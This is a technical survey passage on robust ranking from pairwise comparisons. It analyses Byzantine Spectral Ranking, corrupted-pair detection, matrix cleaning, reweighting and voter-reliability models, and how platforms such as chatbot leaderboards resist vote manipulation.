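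The limit of ten protects unusual voters because the method removes a voter's answers only if enough others deviate under the same pattern. Without the limit, it would remove everyone who is marked under some pattern, which is the whole panel. For any voter, honest or not, one pattern matches their answers exactly, with a plus wherever they chose A. Under that pattern their sum is 8 above the honest average, the largest deviation possible in this example.

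A single voter who gave the colluders' answers would not be filtered out, but would shift A's win rate in each pair by only half a percentage point. Datar and colleagues see keeping such voters as an advantage over trying to identify every Byzantine voter, because a voter who does no measurable harm may have cast useful votes on other pairs.

### The error bound

Let $\epsilon$ measure how far the Byzantine voters are from a majority, so that $F \le K(1-\epsilon)/2$. A Byzantine fraction of 20% gives $\epsilon = 0.6$. The theorem assumes a random comparison graph that includes each pair with probability $p \ge 10C^2 \log n/n$, honest voters who all follow the same BT weights, and panels of at least $18\,d_{\max}/\epsilon^2$ voters. Then

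$$\text{relative L2 error} \;\le\; 480\, b^{5/2} \max\left(\frac{d_{\max}}{k},\; \sqrt{\frac{\log k}{d_{\min}}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1 - 6n^{-C/8} - 16n^{1-1.5C^2}$. As before, $b$ is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest.

In the proof, each honest voter's signed sum adds up $d_i$ independent answers, so by Hoeffding's inequality it differs from the honest average by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $2k^{-Q}$. Nearly all honest voters must be within $\delta$ for all $2^{d_i}$ patterns at once, so the panel size must be proportional to the number of opponents. Because honest voters are a majority, the median is close to the honest average, whatever the Byzantine voters do.

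Two kinds of Byzantine voter can survive the filter, and each accounts for one term in the bound. Some deviate wildly but are too few to reach the limit of roughly $8d_{\max}$. Their effect is proportional to their share of the panel, which gives the term $d_{\max}/k$. This term matters at the smallest panel size the theorem allows, where the limit is about $0.44\epsilon^2$ of the panel. At that size, the filter keeps any bloc smaller than about 18% of the voters, however it votes.

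The other colluders can avoid being marked because an honest voter's sum naturally varies by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, and they can all lean that far in the same direction. This shifts the observed win rates by the colluders' share times an amount on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Larger panels also contain more colluders, so the operator can reduce the shift only by asking each voter about more opponents. With honest voters, Rank Centrality has no such floor because its error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{kd}$.

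The same limit appears in learning a probability distribution from batches of samples, one batch per source, when some sources are hostile. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017) uses a similar idea to BSR, counting how many samples in each batch fall into a chosen subset of outcomes. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) replaces this with a filter that runs in polynomial time. Its error bound includes a term of order $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ divided by the square root of the batch size, where $\epsilon$ is now the hostile fraction. That term shrinks as the hostile fraction falls, whereas in BSR's bound a lower fraction only permits smaller panels. This suggests that BSR's guarantee could be improved, although the result doesn't transfer directly because BT votes have a different structure.

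### The fast version

Trying every pattern is usually impossible, since 105 opponents give about $4 \times 10^{31}$ patterns for each item. When $p$ is as small as the theorem allows, the running time is polynomial in $n$, but with an exponent of at least $5C^2 + 1$.

The fast version, FBSR, splits each item's opponents into groups of about $\log_2 n$ and runs the filter on each group with a new panel. A group of that size has only about $n$ patterns. With 200 items and 105 opponents per item, each item has 14 groups of seven or eight opponents and fewer than 3,000 patterns in total. Datar and colleagues give the running time as $O(n^2)$, which leaves out some logarithmic factors.

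For $p = 10C^2 \log n/n$ and $k \ge 18(2 + C/8)\log n/\epsilon^2$, the relative L2 error is again at most $480\,b^{5/2}$ times the larger of two terms, with probability at least $1 - (6 + 240C^2)\,n^{-C/8}$. The first term is now $(\log n)/k$, and the second is $\sqrt{(\log\log n)/(\log n)}$.

Splitting the opponents into groups makes it easier for colluding voters to avoid the filter. They can shift their votes in each group by about the square root of the group size without being detected, and these shifts add up. With 14 groups, the total is about $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$ times what would go undetected if the filter were applied to all the opponents together. The number of groups stays bounded as $n$ grows, so splitting changes the constant but not the rate.

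### Why no method works at one half

BSR tolerates any Byzantine fraction below one half, and Datar and colleagues prove that no method can do better. Suppose half the items are light, with weight 1, and half are heavy, with weight $b$. Call these weights $\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be the same weights with the two halves swapped. Now consider two situations:

- The true weights are $\pi$. Voters in the first camp are honest, and those in the second are Byzantine and vote exactly as honest voters would if the weights were $\pi'$.
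- The true weights are $\pi'$. The second camp is honest, and the first camp votes as if the weights were $\pi$.

In both situations the first camp votes according to $\pi$ and the second according to $\pi'$. If the camps are the same size, the data have exactly the same distribution, so no algorithm can tell the situations apart. An algorithm that was accurate more than half the time in each would sometimes have to produce one set of weights close to both $\pi$ and $\pi'$. That is impossible, because the distance between them doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. (The paper's formula for $\pi$ has a 1 in both cases, where the second should be a $b$.)

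With $b = 3$, any algorithm has a relative error of at least 0.447 at least half the time in one of the two situations. Giving every item the same weight has exactly that error, so the votes don't help in this example. If more than half the voters are Byzantine, the extra ones can cast meaningless votes, which leaves two equal camps.

The full version tolerates a Byzantine fraction of up to one half, but the panels it needs grow sharply near that limit, from 50 times $d_{\max}$ at 20% to 1,800 times $d_{\max}$ at 45%.

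A few trusted votes would break the symmetry. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) makes a similar argument for people who rate items, but its method doesn't need a reliable majority because the operator rates some of the items too. The limit of one half therefore applies to operators who have no independent way to check any of the voters.

### How large the ranking would have to be

The constants make the guarantee useless at any realistic size. With 200 items, the second term in the fast version's bound is 0.56, so the bound is 269 even if all the weights are nearly equal. Equal weights for every item always give a relative error below 1. The bound would fall below 1 only if the number of items had about 1.5 million digits. The full version can use denser graphs, but it would still need about 5 million opponents per item and panels of 2.4 billion voters.

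The stated probability is also a problem, because with fewer than about 7,000 items it can be positive only if $p$ is greater than 1, whatever the value of $C$.

As specified, the filter does nothing at ordinary values of $n$. Datar and colleagues point out that a voter's sum in a group of about $\log n$ opponents can't be $5\delta$ from the median until $n$ reaches about $1.18 \times 10^{21}$. Below that, the algorithm is identical to Rank Centrality. Their calculation sets the panel size $k$ to $\log n$, far less than the theorem requires. With the panel size required for 20% Byzantine voters, $C = 1$ and groups of $\log_2 n$ opponents, the threshold for $n$ is about $10^{34}$.

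Much of this comes from the factor of 5, which is larger than necessary. The proof shows that more than half of all voters are within $\delta$ of the honest average. The median must then also be within $\delta$, so every typical honest voter is within $2\delta$ of the median. The paper places the median only within $4\delta$ of the average. Setting the threshold at $2\delta$ would lower the figure from $10^{34}$ to about 15,000 items, although at that size the filter could catch only voters who contradict a nearly unanimous panel on every question.

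The limit on marked voters causes a similar problem. For the paper's main experiment, with 200 items and 100 voters per panel, the formula gives a limit of just over 100, so the filter couldn't remove anyone even if it marked the whole panel.

### Results on synthetic votes

Datar and colleagues replaced both thresholds in their experiments. They marked voters whose sums were at least $1 + \sqrt{s}$ from the median, where $s$ is the size of the group, and removed them once $k/20$ were marked, or five in a panel of 100. The theorem would require panels of about 580 voters for a Byzantine fraction of 20%, so the experiments test a practical filter based on the same idea rather than the guarantee itself.

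The simulated votes were those from the earlier comparison of four Byzantine strategies. With 20% Byzantine voters, the results were:

| Byzantine strategy | L2 error, Rank Centrality | L2 error, FBSR | Tau, Rank Centrality | Tau, FBSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Opposite | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Probabilistic opposite | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
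| Random subset | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The filter helped most against the opposite strategy. When 30% of voters were Byzantine, that strategy lowered Rank Centrality's tau to 0.15, while FBSR's was still 0.96. With no Byzantine voters, the two methods had almost the same tau.

The fixed-order strategy was the hardest for the filter. Datar and colleagues describe FBSR as about twice as accurate against this strategy, but its relative advantage shrank as the share of Byzantine voters grew. FBSR cut the error from 0.14 to 0.04 with 10% Byzantine voters, and from 0.40 to 0.23 with 30%.

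This fits how the filter works. Suppose the stronger item in each pair wins 70% of honest votes. Under the pattern that matches a voter's answers, each vote for the weaker item adds 0.7 to their distance from the honest average, and each vote for the stronger one adds 0.3. For a group of eight opponents, the threshold is 3.8. Someone who always votes for the weaker item reaches 5.6. Voters who share a random order that puts the stronger item first in five of the eight pairs reach only 3.6, so the filter misses the whole bloc in that group.

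Unlike Rank Centrality, FBSR improved as the number of items grew. With 20% fixed-order voters and panels as large as the number of items, its error fell from 0.133 with 50 items to 0.094 with 250. Datar and colleagues attribute the slow fall to the bound's second term, but that term shrinks by only 6% over this range, while the error fell by 29%. Something else must account for most of the improvement, perhaps the larger panels.

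None of the four strategies tries to evade the filter, although the Byzantine model assumes that the attackers know the algorithm. Evasion looks easy with the experimental settings. Suppose an item has a group of eight equally strong opponents, and 20 colluders in a panel of 100 want to push it down. If they always vote against it, they are 4 from the honest average and risk removal. If each of them instead votes for it once, with the exceptions spread evenly over the eight opponents, they are only 3 from the honest average when every opponent has a plus. Under any other pattern, too few of them stand out together to reach the limit of five, so most should survive. The item's observed win rate falls from 50% to 42.5%, compared with 40% if they had always voted against it and none had been removed. The table therefore shows how FBSR performs against attackers who ignore the filter, and a real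 attacker could probably do better.

### Results on sushi rankings

The only test on real preferences uses 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, also available as PrefLib's *Sushi Data* (2014). Each ranking implies 45 pairwise votes. Each item has nine opponents and so only 512 possible patterns of wins and losses, which allowed Datar and colleagues to run the full version of BSR. The table shows the relative L2 error.

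| Byzantine strategy | Rank Centrality, 10% | BSR, 10% | Rank Centrality, 20% | BSR, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Opposite with random swaps | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Fixed order | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

BSR more than halved the error under the opposite strategy, which was the most damaging to Rank Centrality. When 15% or 20% of voters followed a fixed order, BSR did no better than Rank Centrality. When 5% of voters used the opposite order with random swaps, BSR's error was 0.135, compared with 0.09 for Rank Centrality.

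A lower error didn't always mean a good ranking. With 20% opposite voters, tau was 0.51 for BSR and 0.38 for Rank Centrality. Datar and colleagues attribute the small gains in tau to how close the weights are, since half of the sushi fall between 0.085 and 0.13. The comparison also favours Rank Centrality, because its output on the uncorrupted rankings served as the true weights.

### What the method asks of a platform

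Assigning questions to voters can be a bigger obstacle than collecting enough votes. For 100 items and 20% Byzantine voters, the fast version's conditions with $C = 1$ require about 46 opponents per item and 490 votes per pair. That is 1.1 million votes, or twice as many if the operator asks about each pair once for each of its items, as the pseudocode does. Arena has collected more than that, but its visitors vote on whichever two models the site draws, for as long as they like. BSR needs each voter to judge one item against a whole group of opponents, and the operator has to assign these questions before any votes arrive.

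The voters also need stable identities. The theory assumes a limit on the fraction of Byzantine voters in the pool from which the operator draws panels. If one attacker can open thousands of accounts, that fraction can exceed one half, and then no filter of this kind is guaranteed to work.

A more basic limitation is that honest voters may not agree. The theorem assumes that they all follow the same BT weights and answer each question independently. A sincere minority with its own taste looks just like a colluding bloc, so the filter may remove it. In the earlier college-admissions example, this minority could be the low-income students who need the information that most users would rather not see.

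Even one person's answers are rarely independent. Someone who dislikes an item will probably vote against it most of the time, so honest voters' sums vary more than the thresholds allow. In the sushi data, a person who ranks an item last votes against it all nine times. The synthetic votes have neither problem.

### Methods that ask less of voters

Later work reduces some of these demands, but usually by changing the kind of vote or weakening the guarantee. Datar and colleagues leave open whether a panel could be smaller than order $\log n$.

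Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, give an efficient spectral filter for the Mallows model, in which honest rankings scatter around a central one. The filter finds the central ranking despite colluding voters, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of items. However, it needs voters to rank every item, which few people could do for 100 language models.

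*Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) instead gives up part of the order. Its Downward Merge procedure starts from a consensus ranking and merges items into tied groups. This makes the result harder to attack, because the closest pairs are the ones a few hostile voters can reverse.

One can also use a simple rule and calculate how much corruption it withstands. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) does this for voters who exchange rankings over a network with no central server. Corrupted voters may submit any ranking but must then follow the protocol, so they are weaker than Byzantine voters. The guarantee covers only a small fraction of corrupted voters, about 2.4% for a Borda ranking of seven items whose closest neighbours differ by 0.8 in average rank. In simulations where corrupted voters submitted the reverse of the true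 order, Borda and a rule based on pairwise majorities both withstood much higher fractions than their guarantees.

Capping each voter's influence avoids the need for assigned questions. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, let people score only a few items each, and ensure that removing any one voter changes an item's score by at most a chosen amount $L$. So $F$ hostile voters can move a score by at most $FL$, even if nobody else has scored that item. An ordinary median has no such protection, because a lone voter can set it to anything. One of their building blocks adds a penalty to the median and chooses the score $z$ that minimises

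$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_{v} |z - \theta_v|,$$

where $\theta_v$ is the score from voter $v$. With $L = 0.1$, a lone voter who submits 1,000 moves the result to only 0.1. The cost is that honest voters have less influence too. If five of them all submit 1, the result is 0.5, and it takes ten to reach 1.

This guarantee differs from BSR's. It limits the damage from a given number of hostile voters, but the limit grows with that number, so it doesn't protect against a fixed fraction of a growing population. The method can recover preferences that all voters share if enough of them take part and every two voters have scored some of the same items differently. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no method with capped influence can always recover the preferences of a mere majority.

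*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) combines capped influence with pairwise comparisons and a defence against fake accounts. The system fits a generalised BT model to each user's comparisons separately, puts the scores on a common scale, and combines them with a rule that caps each user's influence. Users gain trust by verifying an email address from an approved domain or by having trusted users vouch for them. On any one item, users with little trust share extra voting power of at most 2 votes plus a tenth of the trusted total, however many accounts there are.

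If 20 fully trusted users have publicly rated a video, fake accounts can have at most 4 votes in total, however many there are. At the final combining step, with $L = 0.1$, those votes can move the video's score by at most 0.4. That is still a large change, enough to move a video from 0 to 37 on the displayed scale of −100 to 100.

The system has run since September 2023 on Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos. By September 2024, more than 10,000 users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. For that many videos, the conditions for FBSR would require over 700 million votes, even with no Byzantine voters.

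## Handling corrupted pairs, uneven sampling and unreliable voters

Sync-Rank works best when errors are random, and Byzantine Spectral Ranking needs a platform that can ask each voter many questions. Many datasets meet neither condition. A table of match results has no voters, and a leaderboard that keeps adding models has far more votes on its old pairs than on its new ones. Other methods handle these cases, each with its own assumptions.

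### When a few pairs are wholly wrong

Sometimes the results are worthless for only a few pairs. A data-entry error might swap the winner and loser for one pair of teams, or one attacker might cast every vote on a rarely compared pair. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary who knows the true weights and all the honest results. The adversary can change the win rates of some pairs, delete other pairs, and add made-up results for pairs that were never compared. The remaining pairs have only honest BT votes, whereas Byzantine voters can affect every pair a little.

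The true weights may be impossible to recover even with unlimited votes on the honest pairs. One example in the paper has five items with weights in the proportions 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, and seven compared pairs. Only three of those pairs link items 1 and 2 to the other items. If the adversary changes these three to fit the weights 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12, item 2 ranks first and item 1 rises from last to second. All seven win rates then follow BT exactly, so no test of the model can detect the corruption. Changing two of the three would also be enough, because the false weights would match six of the seven pairs and the true weights only five.

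Agarwal and colleagues prove that this is the only kind of corruption that makes recovery impossible. With unlimited votes, the data determine the true weights if and only if, for every split of the items into two groups, most of the compared pairs between the groups are uncorrupted. This condition is enough because any set of false weights fails on at least one split. When one group contains the items whose false weights are largest relative to their true weights, every uncorrupted pair between the groups contradicts the false weights. The false weights can therefore match only corrupted pairs there, which are a minority.

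A graph with a weak link is therefore easy to corrupt. Suppose there are two groups of 50 items, every pair within a group has been compared, and each item has also been compared with one item from the other group. An adversary can make the groups' relative position unrecoverable by corrupting only 26 of the 2,500 pairs, which affects at most one of each item's 50 comparisons. In two real datasets, of GIFs and YouTube videos, Agarwal and colleagues found places where corrupting a single pair would be enough.

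Random comparison graphs have no weak links of this kind. On such graphs, the true weights are recoverable if the adversary corrupts less than a quarter of each item's pairs, and may not be if it corrupts more. The threshold is a quarter because, when the items are split into two equal groups, about half of an item's opponents are in the other group, and the adversary needs to corrupt half of those pairs.

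This also gives a quick way to check a proposed set of weights. On a random graph, only the true weights match more than three quarters of every item's pairs. A simple majority isn't enough, because false weights can match all the pairs within each half of the items and nearly half of the pairs between the halves.

### Finding the bad pairs from inconsistent loops

Under BT, the odds around any loop of comparisons multiply to 1 (as described in the section on testing the model). If a loop's odds don't, it must contain at least one bad pair, and comparing several loops can show which pairs are bad.

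Suppose A, B, C and D have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, and every pair has met. All the win rates are right except that D appears to be a 4 to 1 favourite over B, when the true odds are 4 to 1 in B's favour. Multiplying the odds around the triangles A–B–C and A–C–D gives 1 for each. The product is 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 for B–C–D and 1/16 for A–B–D. B against D is the only pair that appears in both of the triangles whose product is not 1.

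On a large graph, Agarwal and colleagues do this with a linear program:

1. Give each pair a suspicion score $x$ between 0 and 1.
2. Require the scores around every short inconsistent loop to add up to at least 1.
3. Cap the total suspicion on each item's pairs, because the adversary can corrupt only a limited share of them.
4. Find the scores with the smallest total, and delete every pair whose score is above a threshold.
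5. Run a version of Rank Centrality on the pairs that remain.

If we ignore the cap, the optimal solution in the example gives the pair B and D a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0. The method may also delete some uncorrupted pairs, which does no harm if the graph stays connected.

For a random graph in which each item has about $np$ opponents, the method provably works if the corrupted share of each item's pairs is at most

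$$\frac{\log(np)}{125 \log n}.$$

On sparse graphs, where $np$ is on the order of $\log n$, the share of corrupted pairs that the guarantee allows shrinks slowly towards zero as the number of items grows. It stays constant on dense graphs because every corrupted pair belongs to many short loops. Even when every pair has met, the formula allows only 0.8%, whereas recovery becomes impossible at 25%. An item therefore needs at least 125 opponents before the guarantee covers a single corrupted pair.

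If each pair has $L$ votes and no weight is more than $b$ times another, the total error in the weights is at most a constant times $b^2 \log b \sqrt{\log n / L}$. Agarwal and colleagues say that this matches the best rate for honest votes. However, unlike the bound for Rank Centrality in the first section, this one doesn't shrink as items gain opponents. This is probably because the pruning can miss corrupted pairs that are only slightly wrong, and these can all be wrong in the same direction.

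The simulations went far beyond what the guarantee covers. They used 50 items with about eight opponents each and roughly 1,565 votes per pair, and the adversary tried to push a random half of the items down the ranking. The corrupted share ranged from 5% to 25%. The pruning method's error hardly changed until the share became too large, while the errors of a maximum-likelihood fit and an ordinary spectral method rose steadily. Results on two real sets of rankings were similar, although items there had so few opponents that a 25% share meant about one bad pair per affected item.

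These experiments can't have used the published settings, so, as with Byzantine Spectral Ranking, they support the idea more than the theorem. With eight opponents per item, the cap on suspicion is so low that no solution exists once any loop is inconsistent. The published tolerance for chance errors is also too wide. For 50 items with a tenfold range of weights, it can't be applied to loops of five until each pair has about 38,000 votes.

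### Repairing a full table of win rates

Another way to find corrupted pairs is to look at the whole table of log-odds at once. Under BT the entry for $i$ and $j$ is $\theta_i - \theta_j$, so any two rows differ only by a constant, and the table has rank two however many items there are. A corrupted pair breaks this pattern at one entry in each of two rows.

*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) uses this to clean preference data before a language model is trained on it. It applies robust principal component analysis, which splits a matrix into a low-rank part and a part with few non-zero entries. The algorithm alternates between fitting the best rank-two table and treating the largest differences from it as corruption. It then converts the cleaned table back into win rates and ranks the items by how many others each one beats more than half the time. If some pairs have no votes,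 another algorithm first fills in the gaps, also assuming rank two.

Unlike the loop method, this one doesn't need BT to be exactly true, because rank two also allows some tables in which the win probability depends on more than a difference in scores. But every pair in the table needs enough votes to avoid a unanimous result, since a unanimous result makes the log-odds infinite.

For a full table of $n$ items, the guarantee allows at most $n/(1024\mu^2)$ corrupted pairs per item, where $\mu$ measures how much a few items dominate the pattern and is at least 1. The guarantee therefore covers no corruption with fewer than 1,024 items, or with fewer than about 2,048 if the scores are evenly spaced. At these sizes, the theorem also requires billions of votes on every pair. The paper's formula for $\mu$ seems to be missing a factor. Taken literally, it would mean that the guarantee covers no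 corruption for any number of items.

The guarantee for tables with missing entries is weaker still. It holds only if the corruption in each entry is no larger than roughly the smallest difference between any two scores, divided by the number of items, ignoring logarithmic factors. An error that small would rarely reverse even the closest pair.

In simulations with 500 items, Nguyen and colleagues corrupted up to about 100 of each item's pairs by adding or subtracting 5 to 10 from the log-odds. A shift of 5 gives one side of an even contest a 99.3% chance of winning. The method kept its error low and did better than maximum likelihood, Rank Centrality and average win rates in every case. But the corruptions were huge and had random signs, which makes them easy to separate from a smooth table. An adversary who shifted a block of entries to fit a second set of scores, as in the five-item example,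 would be much harder to detect.

### When extra honest votes increase the error

Suppose now that BT is true and every vote is honest, but some pairs are compared much more often than others. Lee, Makur and Singh (2026), in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries*, assume that every pair has at least a base probability $p$ of being compared. An adversary can raise this probability for any pairs, but can't lower it or change any votes.

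The adversary can represent ordinary data collection as well as an attacker. Lee and colleagues give the example of a database that covers one set of items at first and a larger set later, so pairs from the original set are over-represented. The same happens on a leaderboard that adds new models.

Adding honest comparisons can weaken the accuracy guarantees for spectral methods, because the guarantees depend on the spectral gap and extra comparisons can shrink it. The gap is defined by a random walk that moves at each step from the current item to a random opponent, regardless of which is stronger. It equals 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the walk's transition matrix. A small gap means that the relative position of some groups of items is poorly known, as explained in the first section.

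For example, the gap is 1 if the only comparisons are between A and each of B, C and D. Adding a comparison between B and C reduces it to 0.77, because the token can now move back and forth between B and C without returning to A, its only route to D.

Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary Rank Centrality remains accurate under uneven sampling if the gap stays above a fixed value and no item's comparisons are too concentrated on a few opponents. With $k$ votes per pair, the largest error in any weight, relative to the largest weight, is then on the order of $\sqrt{\log n/(npk)}$, the same as under uniform sampling. This covers items in a fixed number of groups, such as chess players from different countries, if pairs within a group are at most a constant factor more likely to be compared than pairs across groups. The constants are again impractical, because the theorem needs more than $10{,}240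 \log n$ opponents per item, which is possible only with about 120,000 items or more.

However, the gap is an imperfect guide to the actual error. Rank Centrality divides every hop probability by the largest number of opponents any item has, so a single item with many opponents slows the token everywhere and shrinks the gap. This slowdown doesn't change the token's long-run share of time at each item, so the scores stay the same.

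Extra votes can also make Rank Centrality less precise. Suppose two equally strong items have 100 votes between them, so that their log-odds have a standard error of 0.20. Now add 100 votes between each of them and a third item that is ten times as strong. By a large-sample calculation, the standard error falls to 0.19 with a maximum-likelihood fit but rises to 0.26 with Rank Centrality. Lopsided contests give noisy estimates of the odds, and Rank Centrality gives them too much weight. With many votes per pair, extra comparisons can increase Rank Centrality's standard error for the gap between two items by at most a factor of $\sqrt{b}$, however many items there are, and they can't increase the maximum-likelihood fit's standard error at all.

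### Reweighting the comparisons

To restore the gap, Lee and colleagues multiply the token's probability of hopping between $i$ and $j$ by a weight $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. Both directions get the same weight, so the flows still balance at the true BT weights. Reducing the weights of over-represented pairs makes the graph behave more like a uniform random one.

Suitable weights must exist. The adversary only adds pairs, so the data still contain a uniform random graph, and giving its pairs a weight of 1 and the others 0 would recover it. Nobody knows which pairs those are, but one can search for the weights that maximize the graph's connectivity, measured by the second-smallest eigenvalue of the weighted Laplacian matrix, while limiting each item's total weight. This is a semidefinite program, and an algorithm from 2024 gets within a factor of two of the best value in nearly linear time.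 The algorithm uses only the comparison graph and does not use the outcomes of the comparisons.

With these weights, the largest relative error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{npk}} + \sqrt{\frac{n \log n}{(np)^3 k}}.$$

Ignoring constants, the second term is no larger than the first once $np$ reaches about $\sqrt{n}$, or about 32 opponents per item when there are 1,000 items. Below that, the bound is worse than for uniform sampling, although Lee and colleagues suspect that a better proof could remove the difference. The theorem also requires at least 10,240 votes per pair.

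The first simulation used three equal groups of items. Every pair within the first group was compared, as was every pair between the first and second groups. No items from the first group were compared with items from the third, and all other pairs were compared only occasionally. As the number of items rose from 30 to 135, the gap fell towards zero without reweighting but stayed roughly constant with it. Reweighting also reduced the error, especially in the larger tests. In the second simulation, where pairs were chosen uniformly at random, reweighting still increased the gap but didn't reduce the error, so a larger gap doesn't always mean a better ranking.

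For most platforms, a maximum-likelihood fit is a simpler remedy because it already gives noisy contests less weight. Neither approach helps if the BT model is wrong and important pairs are missing, as in the earlier four-item chain.

### Estimating each voter's reliability

When a platform knows who cast each vote, it can estimate how reliable each voter is at the same time as it estimates the scores. Xi Chen, Paul Bennett, Kevyn Collins-Thompson and Eric Horvitz introduced a model of this kind, Crowd-BT, in 2013. It gives each voter $v$ a reliability $\eta_v$ between 0 and 1. If $p_{ij}$ is the BT probability that $i$ beats $j$, then

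$$P(v \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \eta_v\, p_{ij} + (1-\eta_v)(1-p_{ij}).$$

A reliability of 1 describes an honest voter, 1/2 a careless voter who answers at random, and 0 a voter who flips every answer. One can fit the model by alternately updating the scores and the reliabilities until both converge.

For example, suppose a voter has judged 50 pairs, and in each pair the current scores give one item, the favourite, an 80% chance of being chosen. An honest voter should choose the favourite about 40 times, a careless one 25 times and a flipping one 10 times. If this voter chose it 25 times, their estimated reliability is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.12, and their votes then have no effect on the scores. Votes from someone with a reliability near 0 are still useful, because the model reverses them.

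With only five votes, the standard error would be about 0.37, which is too large to tell an honest voter from a careless one. Votes between evenly matched items contain no information about the voter, because when $p_{ij}$ is 1/2 the formula gives 1/2 for every reliability.

The votes alone can't determine which group of voters is honest, because reversing all the scores and replacing every $\eta_v$ with $1-\eta_v$ leaves every probability unchanged. The model therefore also needs an assumption about the majority, which in practice is that most voters are honest.

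A single reliability score per voter can't describe someone who votes honestly except when one model appears. If that model is in a twentieth of their contests, their score will still be high. An honest voter with unusual tastes can also be mistaken for a careless one. This approach therefore handles careless crowd workers much better than a company promoting its own product.

### Flipping voters without identities

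Suh, Tan and Zhao (2017) looked for the top $K$ items when some voters flip their answers and nobody records who cast which vote. As Agarwal and colleagues describe it, the votes come from a mixture of two BT models, the true one and its inverse. If a known share $f$ of the votes is flipped and an item wins a share $q$ of a contest, its honest win rate is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - 2f}.$$

If 20% of votes are flipped, an observed rate of 60% is corrected to 66.7%. The correction also magnifies chance errors, so the same accuracy requires about $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many votes, where $f$ is the fraction flipped. This factor is 2.8 for 20% flipping and 25 for 40%.

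Estimating an unknown share is harder. Suh, Tan and Zhao use tensor decomposition, a technique for separating mixtures. In principle, one can find the share $f$ by searching for the value that makes the corrected win rates fit BT, but the signal is weak. In an earlier example, 20% flipping lowered A's win rate against C to 68%, while the other two pairs implied 69.2%. With only those three pairs, it would take about 16,000 votes per pair for this discrepancy to reach two standard errors. Any ordinary misspecification could also be mistaken for flipping.

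Correcting for flipped votes matters mainly for the scores, because a minority of voters who flip their votes does little harm to the order, as explained earlier.

### Logins, rate limits and vote screening

A platform can also make hostile votes harder to cast. Arena's measures, covered in an earlier section, include bot protection, rate limits and logins. A rough calculation shows that they work best in combination.

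In the simulations with Chatbot Arena's developers, moving a model from fifth place to first took an estimated 3,127 hostile votes and 206,000 contests. Suppose a platform allows each account 100 contests a day. An attacker with 100 accounts would need about three weeks, and each account would see the target about 31 times and vote for it every time. If the target normally wins half its contests, an honest voter would have about a one in two billion chance of doing the same, so screening would easily find these accounts.

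With 1,000 accounts, the attack would take two days and each account would need to vote for the target only three times. One honest voter in eight would produce the same record, so no test of individual accounts could distinguish these voters from attackers. Rate limits and screening therefore depend on the platform's ability to stop people from opening accounts in bulk. Requiring a phone number or an established email account to log in makes each account more expensive, but also turns away some honest visitors.

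Screening accounts in groups can recover some of the lost statistical power. Three votes for the same model from one new account are no sign of manipulation, but 3,000 votes for it from accounts opened in the same week are hard to explain innocently. A new model that suddenly attracts enthusiasts could produce the same pattern, so someone would have to review the votes before removing them.

### When voters rank every item

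Some surveys and elections ask each voter for a full ranking, which allows other ways of combining votes:

- The Kemeny order has the fewest disagreements with the voters' rankings, counting every pair of items for every voter.
- The Copeland order ranks each item by the number of others it beats by majority, minus the number it loses to.
- The Borda order ranks items by their average place.
- The footrule order ranks items by their median place.

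If one item beats every other by majority, Kemeny and Copeland rank it first, but Borda may not, as in the earlier 51% example. Under strong stochastic transitivity, all three methods agree.

van Elst, Le Caillec and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation*, the February version of the gossip study in the previous section, tested all four with 100 voters and eight items. The honest rankings came from a Mallows model in which each extra disagreement with the true order halves a ranking's probability. They replaced 30% of the rankings, either with random ones or with ones scattered around the reverse of the true order. The table shows how many of the 28 pairs were in the wrong order, averaged over 100 trials.

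| Method | 30% random rankings | 30% around the reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Copeland | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Footrule | 1.04 | 1.26 |

van Elst and colleagues call Kemeny the most robust method, followed by Copeland. The difference between those two is far smaller than chance variation, but both are clearly better than Borda. In terms of Kendall's tau, the gap under reversed rankings is small, at 0.96 for Kemeny and Copeland and 0.94 for Borda.

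Most of the remaining errors seem to be due to chance. Under this Mallows model, two-thirds of honest voters rank any two neighbours correctly. When 30% of rankings are centred on the reversed order, the share of all voters who do so falls to about 57%. Among 100 voters, the majority is wrong about any given pair of neighbours about 9% of the time, or about 0.6 errors over seven pairs. The same calculation for random contamination gives 0.06. Both figures match the results for Kemeny and Copeland, so more voters would remove most of these errors, even with the same share of bad rankings.

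The experiment therefore doesn't show how either method performs under a targeted attack. Suppose hostile voters want B to overtake its neighbour A, and all of them rank B first and A last. With many voters, they need 25% of the votes to reverse the majority between A and B, which Copeland depends on. Under Borda, each hostile vote puts B seven places ahead of A, and they need at most 12.5% of the votes to swap the closest pair of neighbours. Copeland has this advantage only when majorities are clear, because a few hostile voters can reverse a close one.

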